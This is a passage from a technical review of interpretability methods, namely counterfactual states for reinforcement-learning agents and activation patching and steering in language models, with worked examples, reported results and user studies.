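| RACCER-Advance | 100% | 35 s | 0.57 |
| RACCER-Rewind | 100% | 71 s | 0.59 |

GANterfactual-RL also needed about 16 hours of training first, while the others needed none. All four methods found a counterfactual for 99% of the decisions.

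The three conditions are necessary for a realistic state but far from sufficient. A generated state could satisfy them and still have more bikes in total than the system owns, or a heatwave in January. So 82% probably overestimates how often GANterfactual-RL's states are realistic. The 100% for the other methods is more reliable because their states come from the simulator, but this also guaranteed that they would pass the test.

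These constraints do not ensure compatibility. RACCER-Advance can return a state from several steps later, when the weather or demand may have changed for reasons unrelated to the decision. Even the original RACCER, which changed the fewest features, altered almost a third of them.

### Predicting the past from the future

Some agents learn a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after an action, and train partly on its predictions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) adds a *reverse world model*, which predicts the previous state from the next state and the action between them. The reverse model trains on the same recordings as the world model, in reverse order.

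To explain why an agent in state s didn't take action a', the method first uses the ordinary model to predict the state s⁺ that a' would have led to. The reverse model then predicts what came before s⁺, given that the action was a'. The result should be a state in which the agent would have preferred a'.

It isn't obvious why this doesn't simply return s, since taking a' in s is exactly what would lead to s⁺. Bayes' rule gives the reason. Leaving aside the agent's memory of earlier steps, the reverse model learns

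P(previous state x | s⁺, a') ∝ P(s⁺ | x, a') · P(a' | x) · P(x)

where the last two factors come from the recordings. The original state s does well on P(s⁺ | x, a'). But if the agent rarely took a' in states like s, then P(a' | x) is low there, and the model favours states where the agent did take a'. The factor P(x) also favours states that the agent visited often. A well-trained reverse model therefore tends to return typical states without needing a separate loss for realism.

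The recordings include the agent's behaviour while it was still learning, so P(a' | x) is an average over older versions of the agent, and the finished agent might not choose a' in the predicted state. Singh and colleagues evaluated the explanations in a user study, which doesn't give a validity figure to compare with those of the other methods.

Their experiment also made the prediction unusually easy. They deliberately overfitted agents to make coffee in a small game world with a fixed layout, then moved, blocked or removed an object. The reverse model was trained only on the original layout, so it could give a useful answer by reproducing that layout. In a more varied environment, it would have to select which parts of the current scene to keep. The next state s⁺ contains much of that scene, which should help, but an object that never appeared in training may be missing from the prediction.

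Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the reverse model's predictions stay within what the agent saw in training, and that very different counterfactuals might require recordings from wider exploration. This limits the method when the true explanation involves a rare situation, such as a ball on the far side of the screen from the paddle.

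## When an edited internal state leaves the network's normal range

CSE's Space Invaders agent computes six action probabilities from a latent state z of 256 numbers. The probabilities come from a softmax over six scores, which depends only on the differences between the scores. Six scores have five independent differences, each a linear function of z, so z can move any distance in at least 256 − 5 = 251 independent directions without changing the probabilities.

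For example, suppose the paddle agent's last layer received a second latent number u, with a weight of 3 in all three scores. Raising u by 10 would add 30 to every score, so the softmax would return the same probabilities. Even setting u to a million, a value unlike any the agent computes from a real screen, would not change the action distribution.

An ordinary action distribution therefore doesn't show that the latent state behind it is ordinary. With the 32 latent dimensions that Huber and colleagues report, the state could still change in at least 27 independent directions without changing the action probabilities. Such changes don't affect CSE's generator, which receives only the probabilities, but they can matter depending on what someone wants to explain. Olson and colleagues' agent also estimates how well the game is going, and a change that leaves all six probabilities the same can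 still alter this estimate.

The same count applies to searching the latent states directly, without a WAE. Gradient descent changes z only within the remaining five dimensions, and the rest of z keeps its values from the original screen. The edited state then combines a part that favours "right" with a part from a screen where the agent went left, and perhaps no screen produces both.

### Mixing parts of two normal states

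Researchers who study language models create such mixtures on purpose. In *activation patching*, they run a network on two inputs, copy some of the activations from the first run (the source) into the second (the target), and then complete the second run. Suppose a model continues "The queen said that" with "she". If copying part of its activations from a sentence about a king changes the continuation to "he", that part seems to encode the subject's gender.

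This inference assumes that the patched state is one the model could plausibly be in. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that it often isn't. They begin with a network whose normal states for some class fill a disc of radius r in two dimensions. Take two normal states on the edge of the disc, one at (r, 0) and one at (0, r), measured from the centre. A patch that keeps the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which lies at a distance of

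√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

from the centre. Both coordinates are normal by themselves, but their combination is well outside the disc.

Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shapes safe from this problem are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, where any value of one coordinate can occur with any value of another. Coordinates must rarely be this independent in a trained network. In the paddle game, the ball is normally within 20 pixels of the paddle, so if an agent stored their positions as separate coordinates, those coordinates would be correlated. Copying the ball's position from another screen could put the ball 40 pixels from the paddle.

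The proof shows that abnormal combinations exist, not that they are common. If the normal states fill the disc evenly and we patch random pairs, about 9% of the results land outside it. How often this happens in a real network is an empirical matter, and Grant and colleagues measured it for three ways of changing activations in language models with 7 or 8 billion weights:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations under two conditions.
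- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation as a sum of a few learned features, and the approximation replaces the original.
- Boundless DAS is a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns new coordinates for the activations so that a chosen group of them carries one variable, and then patches that group.

Grant and colleagues compared edited and natural activations by their *earth mover's distance*, roughly the smallest average distance the edited ones would have to move to match the natural ones. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They stress that this shows only that the edited states diverge, and that the conclusions researchers drew from them could still be right.

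### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence *harmless* when it does not affect later computation. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a weight matrix W, and v is a change with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output stays the same. The 251 directions in the Atari agent are an example. A divergence can also be harmless for other reasons, for example because later layers use only the sign of some coordinate. An edit that keeps the sign then has no effect, even if it gives the coordinate a value that never normally occurs with the rest of the state.

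A *pernicious* divergence can mislead in two ways. It may activate a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states of the relevant kind, or cause a *dormant* change, which affects behaviour only in untested contexts.

Grant and colleagues construct a small circuit to show the first problem. Its input is a state of four numbers, h₁ to h₄, which feed three ReLU units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
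unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. The average A state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average B state is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so mean-difference patching turns B into A by adding (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
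| A, second: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit succeeds both times by making the scores positive. For the first B state, it works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural state. For the second, it works through unit 1, which natural A states also use. A researcher who saw only the scores would wrongly conclude, in the case of the first state, that the added vector is how this circuit represents the difference between A and B.

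Grant and colleagues then move the first edited state to the nearest weighted average of natural A states. The score returns to zero, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused the effect. However, the same correction also brings the second edited state's score to zero, although that edit used a normal unit. The correction moves both states to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A states, which the circuit doesn't classify as A. Averages of normal states are therefore an unreliable guide to what is normal. This is one reason to steer along a fitted curve of normal activations instead of in a straight line, as *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) does.

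To show a dormant change, Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, whose score also depends on a number from the context. For the first B state, the circuit outputs C only when this number exceeds 1.25. After the edit, the activity of unit 3 lowers the threshold to 0.75. An experimenter who tested the edit only with numbers below 0.75 would see the intended change to A and miss the side effect. Ruling out such effects would require testing every context, which isn't feasible.

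### Do hidden pathways matter in real models?

A four-number circuit shows only that the problem can occur. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had already described a case in a trained language model, where patching a single direction worked by activating a dormant pathway through one layer. Other researchers dispute this interpretation, and such disputes are hard to settle because nobody knows the true mechanism.

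Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways themselves. They added units to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion weights, and set each unit's threshold just above the highest value it reached on any test prompt, so the units stayed inactive on all of those prompts. Switching the units off then showed exactly which edits had depended on them. Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million edits on two simple tasks, choosing between "he" and "she" and making a verb agree with its subject.

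Misleading edits don't always lie far from the network's natural states. Liu and Chen tested distance as a warning sign on successful edits, asking how often a distance measure ranked an edit that needed a planted pathway above one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading edits were usually closer to normal. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small edit change the decision, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

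Checking later layers worked much better. Liu and Chen reran each edited computation while forcing every later unit to stay within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer. If the decision collapsed, it had depended on abnormal activity. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that pushed individual units out of their range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. The disc example has the same problem, since each coordinate of (r, r) is normal on its own.

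In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits relied on units outside their normal range. This is only partly reassuring, because the test would have missed most abnormal combinations. It caught no more than 2.6% of those that Liu and Chen planted. They also found some suspicious cases in one unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B. When they barred DAS from the most natural directions, about 30% of its successes on the verb task relied on units outside their normal range.

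Edits found by optimisation seem the riskiest. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that pushed units out of range, more than 80% of its successes on the pronoun task came through those pathways. Gradient descent follows whichever pathway changes the output most easily, even if the model doesn't normally use it.

The training objective can also push an edit too far. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, study why copying a learned part of an activation often changes the output more than copying all of it. In one small model judging film reviews, copying a single learned direction moved the answer three times as far as switching the whole review. For small changes, the effects of separate parts add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the activation must have moved the answer about two units in the opposite direction for every three the learned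 direction moved it. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to aim for the natural effect instead of rewarding larger ones, most of the excess disappeared.

CSE's relaxed search also rewards ever larger effects. A better target might be the probability that the counterfactual action a' usually has when the agent actually chooses it.

### Training edits to stay near natural states

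To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues use the *Counterfactual Latent* (CL) loss, which compares each edited state with natural states that already have the intended properties. Suppose a patch should produce a state that represents "female" and "plural". They collect natural states from inputs with both properties and average them to get a reference vector h_CL. For an edited state ĥ, the loss is

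L_CL = ½ ‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The loss falls as ĥ approaches the reference in both position and direction. DAS normally trains only to make the patched network give the intended output, with a loss L_DAS. The combined objective is ε · L_CL + L_DAS, where ε sets how much staying near natural states counts.

In the 7-billion-weight model, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the share of patches that gave the intended output. Grant and colleagues also built an artificial task with ten classes, two meaningful dimensions and sixteen dimensions of noise. They applied a modified CL loss there, which covers only the dimensions that carry the variables, and used it without L_DAS:

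| Training loss | Earth mover's distance | Patches with the intended output |
|---|---|---|
| Output only (L_DAS) | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| Modified CL loss only | 0.007 | 99.9% |

The distance fell by more than three quarters without reducing accuracy. Edits trained with the CL loss on one group of classes also transferred better to another group. Over 30 training runs, a smaller distance in training was correlated with higher accuracy on the new classes, and explained 73% of the variation. But the runs also used different losses, so this doesn't prove that the smaller distance caused the higher accuracy.

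The method needs natural examples with the right combination of properties. Such examples were so scarce in the language model experiment that Grant and colleagues had to generate a suitable text for each edit. The reference is also an average, which can be abnormal. In the four-number circuit, the reference for class A would be (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the circuit doesn't classify as A.

Grant and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit. The loss reduces all divergence, harmless or not, and a small divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen's distance results suggest this is a serious gap. Liu and Chen's remedy penalises abnormal activity in the layers after the edit. On GPT-2's pronoun task, when the planted pathways pushed units out of range, the penalty cut the share of successes that came mainly through those pathways from at least 98% to under 5%. The success rate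 also fell, from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they barred the search from the model's natural route, the penalty didn't help much, as nearly all of the remaining successes still used the planted one. They tried the penalty only on GPT-2.

### A diffusion model of activations

Another approach is to make the edit first and then repair the result. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, train a diffusion model on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama language model as it reads web text. They call it a meta-model because it is trained on another model's internal states.

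During training, they mix a real activation z₀ with random noise n:

z_t = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · n

Here t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). The network takes z_t and t as input and learns to predict n − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. Starting from noise and taking small steps opposite to the predicted direction produces a plausible activation.

Luo and colleagues use the meta-model to correct *steering*, in which researchers add a vector to a language model's activations to make its text, say, more positive. A stronger push gives more of the desired quality but eventually ruins the text. The correction has three steps:

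1. Add the steering vector to the activation as usual.
2. Rescale the result and mix it half and half with noise (t = 0.5).
3. Remove the noise with the meta-model in 20 steps, then undo the rescaling.

The noise should hide the fine details of the edited activation, including the abnormal ones, but leave its broad content intact. The meta-model then fills in details typical of real activations.

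Luo and colleagues measured how far the meta-model's own samples are from real activations using the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and spreads of two collections. For the 8-billion-weight Llama model, the distance was 5.93 for the samples, 6.91 for SAE reconstructions, and 2.60 for a second set of real activations. For a 1-billion-weight model, it was 0.53 for the best meta-model, 1.99 for the SAE, and 0.22 for real activations. SAE reconstructions therefore diverge on this measure too. The meta-model does better, but for the larger model its samples are still far from matching real activations.

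They tested the correction on three kinds of steering. The table gives examples where the text was about equally fluent with and without the correction. Steering strengths are multiples of the average activation's length, except in the persona test, where the strength multiplies the steering vector directly.

| Steering of the 8-billion-weight model | Strength without correction | Strength with correction | Fluency without and with correction |
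|---|---|---|---|
| Evil persona | 2.0 | 3.0 | 34 and 34 out of 100 |
| Positive sentiment | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 and 2.6 (lower is better) |
| SAE features | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.56 and 0.65 out of 2 |

At the same level of fluency, the desired quality was stronger in the corrected model's text than in the uncorrected model's. This held for 500 SAE features, three personas with 200 answers each, and positive and negative sentiment over 1,000 opening phrases. A language model judged the text in the first two tests, and a sentiment classifier did so in the third. The corrected model also tolerates stronger steering, but this is weaker evidence that the correction helps, because the noise might cancel part of the steering. In one example, uncorrected steering made the model repeat that it had been a very good student, while the corrected version wrote an ordinary sentence about a story it had loved as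 a child.

The correction helps most when the steering vector is at least as long as the average activation. However, passing *unedited* activations through the same process raised the language model's prediction loss by 0.05 (an SAE raised it by 0.20). *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) found a similar side effect in protein language models. The correction shifted the measured property even without steering, so the researchers had to subtract this shift before judging the effect of steering.

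These tests show that the correction improves the text, but they don't show that it restores the language model's normal mechanism. Liu and Chen point out that the correction considers only the state at the point of the edit. The distance measures that failed in their experiments have the same limitation, although Liu and Chen didn't test the meta-model itself. The meta-model also treats each token's activation separately, and its only information about the surrounding text is what survives in the noisy activation. In the terms used for action distributions, it moves a state towards what is typical but can't ensure that the state is compatible with the rest of the passage.

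The meta-model and CSE's WAE both learn what normal internal states look like, but they apply this knowledge at different points. CSE searches among the WAE's codes, so the WAE limits which latent states the search can reach, and the search can continue until the agent prefers a'. The meta-model acts only after the edit, and because it isn't given the edit's purpose, it may undo part of the edit. CSE then reduces its latent state to a few action probabilities, which hides any abnormality in the other 251 directions. A corrected activation instead goes back into the middle of a language model, where any remaining abnormality can affect every later layer.

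## Natural output distributions in language models

Editing a language model's activations changes its probabilities for the next token, so researchers can judge an edit by checking whether the unedited model ever produces similar probabilities. The equivalent check for an agent is whether an action distribution is typical. This is harder to check for a language model because it has far more possible outputs and may receive almost any prompt.

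In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues simplify the problem by asking questions with only a few sensible answers. One task has questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" Seven starting days and steps of one to seven days give 49 questions, seven for each answer. The other tasks are about months, letters and people's ages.

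Wurgaft and colleagues use a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. For each question, they record a late-layer activation at the last token and the model's probabilities for the next token. They add up the probabilities of the different spellings of each day and group all other tokens as "other", which reduces the output to eight numbers. The model tends to put most of the probability on one day and much of the rest on its neighbours. An even split between Monday and Thursday would be a valid distribution but wouldn't fit this pattern.

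### Measuring the distance between distributions

To measure how far an output is from this pattern, Wurgaft and colleagues use the *Hellinger distance*. It takes the square root of every probability, then calculates the ordinary distance between the results and scales it:

d_H(p, q) = (1/√2) · ‖√p − √q‖ = √(1 − Σ √(p(i) · q(i)))

The distance is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when no outcome is possible under both.

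For example, the distributions (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) over three ordered options are both centred on the middle option, so comparing their means would show no difference. But the sum in the formula is 0.212 + 0.283 + 0.212 = 0.707, which gives a distance of √(1 − 0.707), or about 0.54.

Taking the square roots of probabilities gives more weight to changes in small ones. A rise from 0 to 0.01 changes the square root by 0.1, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 changes it by only 0.007. This makes sense for judging naturalness, because giving some probability to an outcome that had none is a bigger change than slightly raising the probability of a likely one. Square roots also place every distribution on a sphere of radius 1, where researchers can fit curves with ordinary geometry and then square the coordinates to recover probabilities.

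### Two curves

For each day, Wurgaft and colleagues average the activations and output distributions from the seven questions with that answer. After reducing each activation from 4,096 numbers to the 64 directions along which activations vary most, they fit a smooth curve, the *activation manifold*, through the seven average activations. Another curve, the *behaviour manifold*, runs through the average distributions and represents the outputs the model gives without any edit.

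Both curves are loops for weekdays and months and open lines for letters and ages. Goodfire, the company behind the work, attributes the similarity to the training data, where weekdays follow a cycle.

To compare the curves, Wurgaft and colleagues measure the distance between pairs of points along each one. The table shows how well distances in activation space correlate with distances along the behaviour curve:

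| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The near-perfect correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Distance along any curve grows with the number of points passed, so if neighbouring points are about equally spaced on both curves, the distances will correlate almost perfectly whatever the curves' shapes. The low correlations for straight-line distances do show that the activation curve bends a lot, especially for ages. Researchers have to edit the activations to find out whether the bending affects the model's output.

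### Steering along the curve

Suppose we want to move the model's answer from Monday to Thursday. *Linear steering* follows the straight line between the average activations for the two days, h₀ and h₁:

h(t) = (1 − t) · h₀ + t · h₁,  with t going from 0 to 1

*Manifold steering* instead follows the activation curve through Tuesday and Wednesday. Wurgaft and colleagues take 50 points along each path, replace the model's activation with each point in turn, and let the model finish its computation. They average the outputs over 16 questions.

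Manifold steering moves the probability steadily from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday, while linear steering makes it jump between days that aren't adjacent. Near the middle of the linear path, unrelated tokens sometimes get more probability than any single day. This is probably because a straight line between two points on a loop cuts through its interior, where the model's activations don't normally lie.

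A proposal in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) could also explain such jumps. Under this proposal, natural activations lie in separate basins, later layers pull edited activations back into one of them, and steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another. If this is right, a natural output wouldn't prove that the edited activation was natural, because later layers could have corrected it.

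To score a whole path, Wurgaft and colleagues define a *naturalness energy*. For each output p along the path, they find the nearest distribution q on the behaviour curve and calculate the Bhattacharyya distance, which uses the same sum as the Hellinger distance:

d_BC(p, q) = −log Σ √(p(i) · q(i))

This is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.35 for the two three-option distributions above. The energy is the total over the 50 points, so a lower energy means more natural outputs:

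| Task | Manifold steering | Linear steering |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Linear steering has about 2.8 times the energy of manifold steering on average. Dividing the energy by 50 gives the average distance per point. For ages, this is 0.27 with linear steering and 0.10 with manifold steering, so many of the linear outputs must be quite strange. For weekdays, the averages are only 0.019 and 0.007, so most of the linear outputs are probably close to natural, with a few much stranger ones in the middle of the path.

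Linear steering replaces all 4,096 numbers in the activation with an average over several questions, whereas manifold steering changes only the 64 fitted directions and keeps the rest from the current question. Some of manifold steering's advantage could come from this difference rather than from the shape of the path.

Wurgaft and colleagues also extend the method from curves to surfaces. They assign words to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid and give the model a random walk of 2,048 words, and it learns from the walk which words are neighbours. Steering along one dimension of the fitted surface moves the model's predictions up or down the grid with little sideways movement, and steering along the other moves them sideways. Linear steering again makes the predictions jump.

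### Starting from natural outputs

In the reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues start with outputs and look for activations that produce them. They choose 20 distributions along the behaviour curve, for example between Thursday and Sunday, and adjust a path through activation space until the model's outputs along it are as close as possible to these targets in Hellinger distance. CSE works in the opposite direction, from a latent state to an action distribution.

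The search starts from a straight line, and for weekdays its objective never mentions the activation curve. The path still bends towards the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues score the agreement with R², which is 1 when a path lies exactly on the curve:

| Task | Path found from natural outputs | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
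| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

This is good evidence that the curve matters to the model, but it doesn't show that natural outputs require natural activations. A weekday output has only seven independent numbers, while the search can adjust 32 dimensions of the activation. As in the Atari agent, small steps in many directions (here at least 25) therefore leave the output unchanged. The R² score would miss movement in most of these directions, because it is calculated only from the directions in which the curve extends.

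For months, letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues also penalise activations with unusual norms, to stop the search from taking what they call a "high-norm shortcut". This suggests that activations with much larger norms than usual can also produce natural outputs.

### A video world model

Wurgaft and colleagues repeat these tests on a world model for Mountain Car, a simple game in which a car has to build up speed to escape a valley. The model takes a video frame and an action and predicts the next frame. Its encoder turns each frame into 64 numbers, and the researchers fit a curve through the average activations for different car positions.

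Distances along the activation curve correlate at 0.99 with distances along the behaviour curve, while straight-line distances correlate at only 0.06. The activation curve almost closes into a loop because the encoder gives similar activations to the wall on the far left and the goal on the right.

However, this world model outputs images, not probabilities of positions. Wurgaft and colleagues calculate the probabilities themselves, from the distances between an activation v and reference points μ(b) on the activation curve:

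p(b) ∝ exp(−‖v − μ(b)‖ / 0.5)

The behaviour curve is therefore built from the activation curve, so the two were almost certain to match. The reverse test has the same problem. With 128 reference points, these probabilities nearly determine the 64 numbers in the activation, so a search for natural probabilities was almost certain to end near the activation curve.

The predicted frames are better evidence because they come from the model's own decoder. Along the straight line, the car looks blurred or seems to have an ambiguous position, then suddenly appears at the end point. Along the curve, it moves smoothly up the hill. The blurred car resembles CSE's two submarines, where the generator also seems to have combined two positions.

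### Aiming at a specified distribution

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where the expected output is known in advance, unlike the weekday task, where researchers have to learn from the model which distributions are natural. The researchers give a small Llama model a list of whole numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution, for example one with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. Every number from 0 to 999 is a single token, so they can compare the model's output directly with the distribution behind the list. After about 100 numbers, the two match closely.

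Sarfati and colleagues then take activations from lists with a mean of 300 and try to move the output's mean to 500 while keeping its standard deviation at 100. Linear steering adds half the difference between the average activations for means of 700 and 300. When the output's mean reaches 500, its standard deviation is much too large. Steering along a curve through the activations for intermediate means keeps the standard deviation close to 100.

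Linear steering would work here if the logits depended linearly on the activation and the model's outputs were perfectly normal. Since it failed, at least one of these conditions must not hold. Under both conditions, steering halfway between the two end distributions would average their *logits*, which gives exactly the right distribution. The logits of a normal distribution are −(x − mean)² / (2 · 100²) plus a constant, and the average of (x − 300)² and (x − 700)² is (x − 500)² + 200². The extra 200² is the same for every x, so it disappears in the softmax. Averaging the *probabilities* instead would give two humps, with a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224.

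Sarfati and colleagues show these results in plots without a summary score, so it's hard to say how much better the curve is overall. They also find that the mean and the spread interact. Adding the activation change for a new mean to the change for a new spread doesn't give the activations the model has when both change. Controlling both would require fitting a surface to examples of many combinations of mean and spread.

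### Learning the geometry without labels

Fitting these curves requires knowing which answer belongs to each prompt and, for a task like ages, the order of the answers. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) try to learn the geometry from the model's outputs instead. They train an encoder to turn each activation into a short code, so that the distance between two codes matches the Hellinger distance between the corresponding output distributions.

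To steer from one activation to another, they look for the path with the smallest length

L = Σ √(‖J·Δ‖² + ε · ‖Δ‖²)

where Δ is a small step along the path, J·Δ is the resulting change in the code, and ε is a small constant. A path is short if it changes the output as little as possible on the way. The method needs no labels for individual prompts, but someone still has to list the tokens that count as answers, such as the seven days.

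Oozeer and colleagues test it on the same four tasks, using a version of the Llama model trained to follow instructions:

| Task | Energy, learned path | Energy, labelled curve | Energy, straight line | Final target probability, learned path | Final target probability, labelled curve or straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.0085 | 0.1011 | 0.1014 | 0.202 | 0.049 |
| Months | 0.0456 | 0.1152 | 0.1116 | 0.467 | 0.128 |
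| Letters | 0.0352 | 0.0232 | 0.0261 | 0.074 | 0.060 |
| Ages | 0.5308 | 0.2076 | 0.1882 | 0.785 | 0.138 |

The learned path gives the target answer the most probability on every task. It is the most natural path for weekdays and months, but the least natural for letters and ages. For ages, it passes through 14% of the intermediate ages, compared with 95% for the labelled curve.

This rerun is a poor test of manifold steering because its edits evidently didn't steer the model properly. For weekdays, a day was the most probable token at no more than 5% of the points on either path. The labelled curve had almost no advantage over the straight line in the rerun, but this is weak evidence against the original result.

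A weakness of the naturalness energy is that it gives an excellent score to an edit that leaves a natural output unchanged, so it means little without a measure of whether the edit worked. Oozeer and colleagues think this is why the other two methods score better on letters and ages.

The good results may not be due entirely to the learned geometry either. The learned path replaces the whole activation, while the labelled curve and the straight line replace only 64 dimensions. In the original study, linear steering was the method that replaced the whole activation. When Oozeer and colleagues restricted their encoder to the same 64 dimensions, none of the versions they tried could steer the model. They didn't test a straight line that replaces the whole activation, which would have shown how much the learned geometry adds.

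In the weekday experiment, they also calculated a path from the model's response to small changes instead of using the encoder. The two paths differed by only 0.2% of the distance between their end points. This suggests that the encoder is accurate, but both searches start from the same straight line, so the paths would also agree if neither search had moved far from it.

### Natural for which prompts?

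All of these tasks have a short list of possible answers with a known structure. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that concepts like refusal or flattery are harder, because they affect whole passages and don't correspond to a few tokens in a known order. For such a concept, it isn't clear what the behaviour curve would pass through.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, use a measure that works on open-ended text and doesn't need a curve. They rank all tokens by the unedited model's probabilities for the same prompt, then check which tokens gain probability after an edit. When the text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the top 2.5% of tokens in that ranking. This standard is generous, since 2.5% of Llama's vocabulary is about 3,200 tokens. Random edits showed the same pattern, so an edit can pass this test without promoting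 the intended concept.

*RealControlBench* (2026) also compares an edited model with the unedited one on the same prompt. It scores complete outputs instead of next-token probabilities, on both the behaviour the edit should change and abilities it should preserve.

Comparing outputs prompt by prompt avoids a problem with averages, which can differ from every output the model gives. Suppose half of the questions with the answer Wednesday are easy and give Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday probabilities of (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), and the other half are hard and give (0.25, 0.50, 0.25). Their average is (0.15, 0.70, 0.15), which the model doesn't output for any of these questions. The Bhattacharyya distance from this average is 0.034 for the easy questions and 0.021 for the hard ones. Both are larger than 0.019, the average for linear steering on weekdays, so the model's own outputs could score as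 less natural than the steered ones.

Wurgaft and colleagues found this kind of variation when they asked a larger Llama model to add as many as 20 days. Its answers were less certain for larger steps, and its activations formed a series of rings, one for each range of step sizes. Steering around the rings for smaller steps still moved the answer through the days in order, while answers were less certain on the rings for larger steps. A single averaged loop would not show these differences in certainty. The naturalness energies would be easier to interpret if the same score were also reported for individual unedited answers.

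The choice of prompts matters as well. Sarfati and colleagues gave their model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, followed by numbers with a mean of 700. The mean of the model's output adjusted quickly, but its spread grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. So when a list's mean changes partway through, the unedited model can produce unusually wide distributions, somewhat like those from linear steering. If the sample of normal prompts included such lists, some outputs that looked unnatural might turn out to be ordinary.

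## Whether realism makes explanations more useful or more faithful

A counterfactual state can look perfectly real without helping the viewer understand the agent, so researchers have to run user studies to find out whether people learn from these images. Olson and colleagues ran two such studies for CSE, and Huber and colleagues later compared CSE with their own method.

### Do the frames look real?

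In their first study, Olson and colleagues had 30 people who weren't experts in machine learning play Space Invaders for five minutes. Each person then rated 30 frames in random order, from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Ten frames came from the game, ten from CSE, and ten from the simplified version without an encoder, discriminator or WAE.

The average ratings were 1.93 for the simplified version, 4.00 for CSE and 4.97 for genuine frames from the game. A rating of 5 means "most parts real", so people had some doubts even about those.

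The difference in ratings between CSE's frames and real ones wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.458), but this doesn't show that they are equally convincing. The average ratings are almost a point apart, and a test can miss a real difference when there are too few ratings or they vary too much. To show that the frames are equivalent, researchers would have to choose beforehand the largest gap they would accept, then show that the true gap is probably smaller. Olson and colleagues describe CSE's frames as close to faithful but not perfect, which fits the averages.

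### Finding the flawed agent

The second study tested whether the explanations were useful. It had 60 participants and two Space Invaders agents with nearly equal scores, one normal and one that couldn't see its own ship. Participants watched a video of each agent, then guessed which one had a malfunction and what it couldn't see: the aliens, bullets, ship or barriers.

Participants then studied 20 explanations, ten per agent. Each showed the original frame, a changed frame in which the agent would supposedly act differently, and a picture highlighting the differences. Participants ticked the objects the agent seemed to pay attention to, saw a chart of all their ticks, and answered the original questions again.

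Half of the participants saw CSE's frames, and the other half saw *nearest-neighbour explanations*, which are real frames from recorded play. Each of these was the closest match in which the agent took a different action.

| Explanation | Found the flawed agent before | Found the flawed agent after | Also named the flaw after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSE | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Nearest neighbour | 63% | 47% | 17% |

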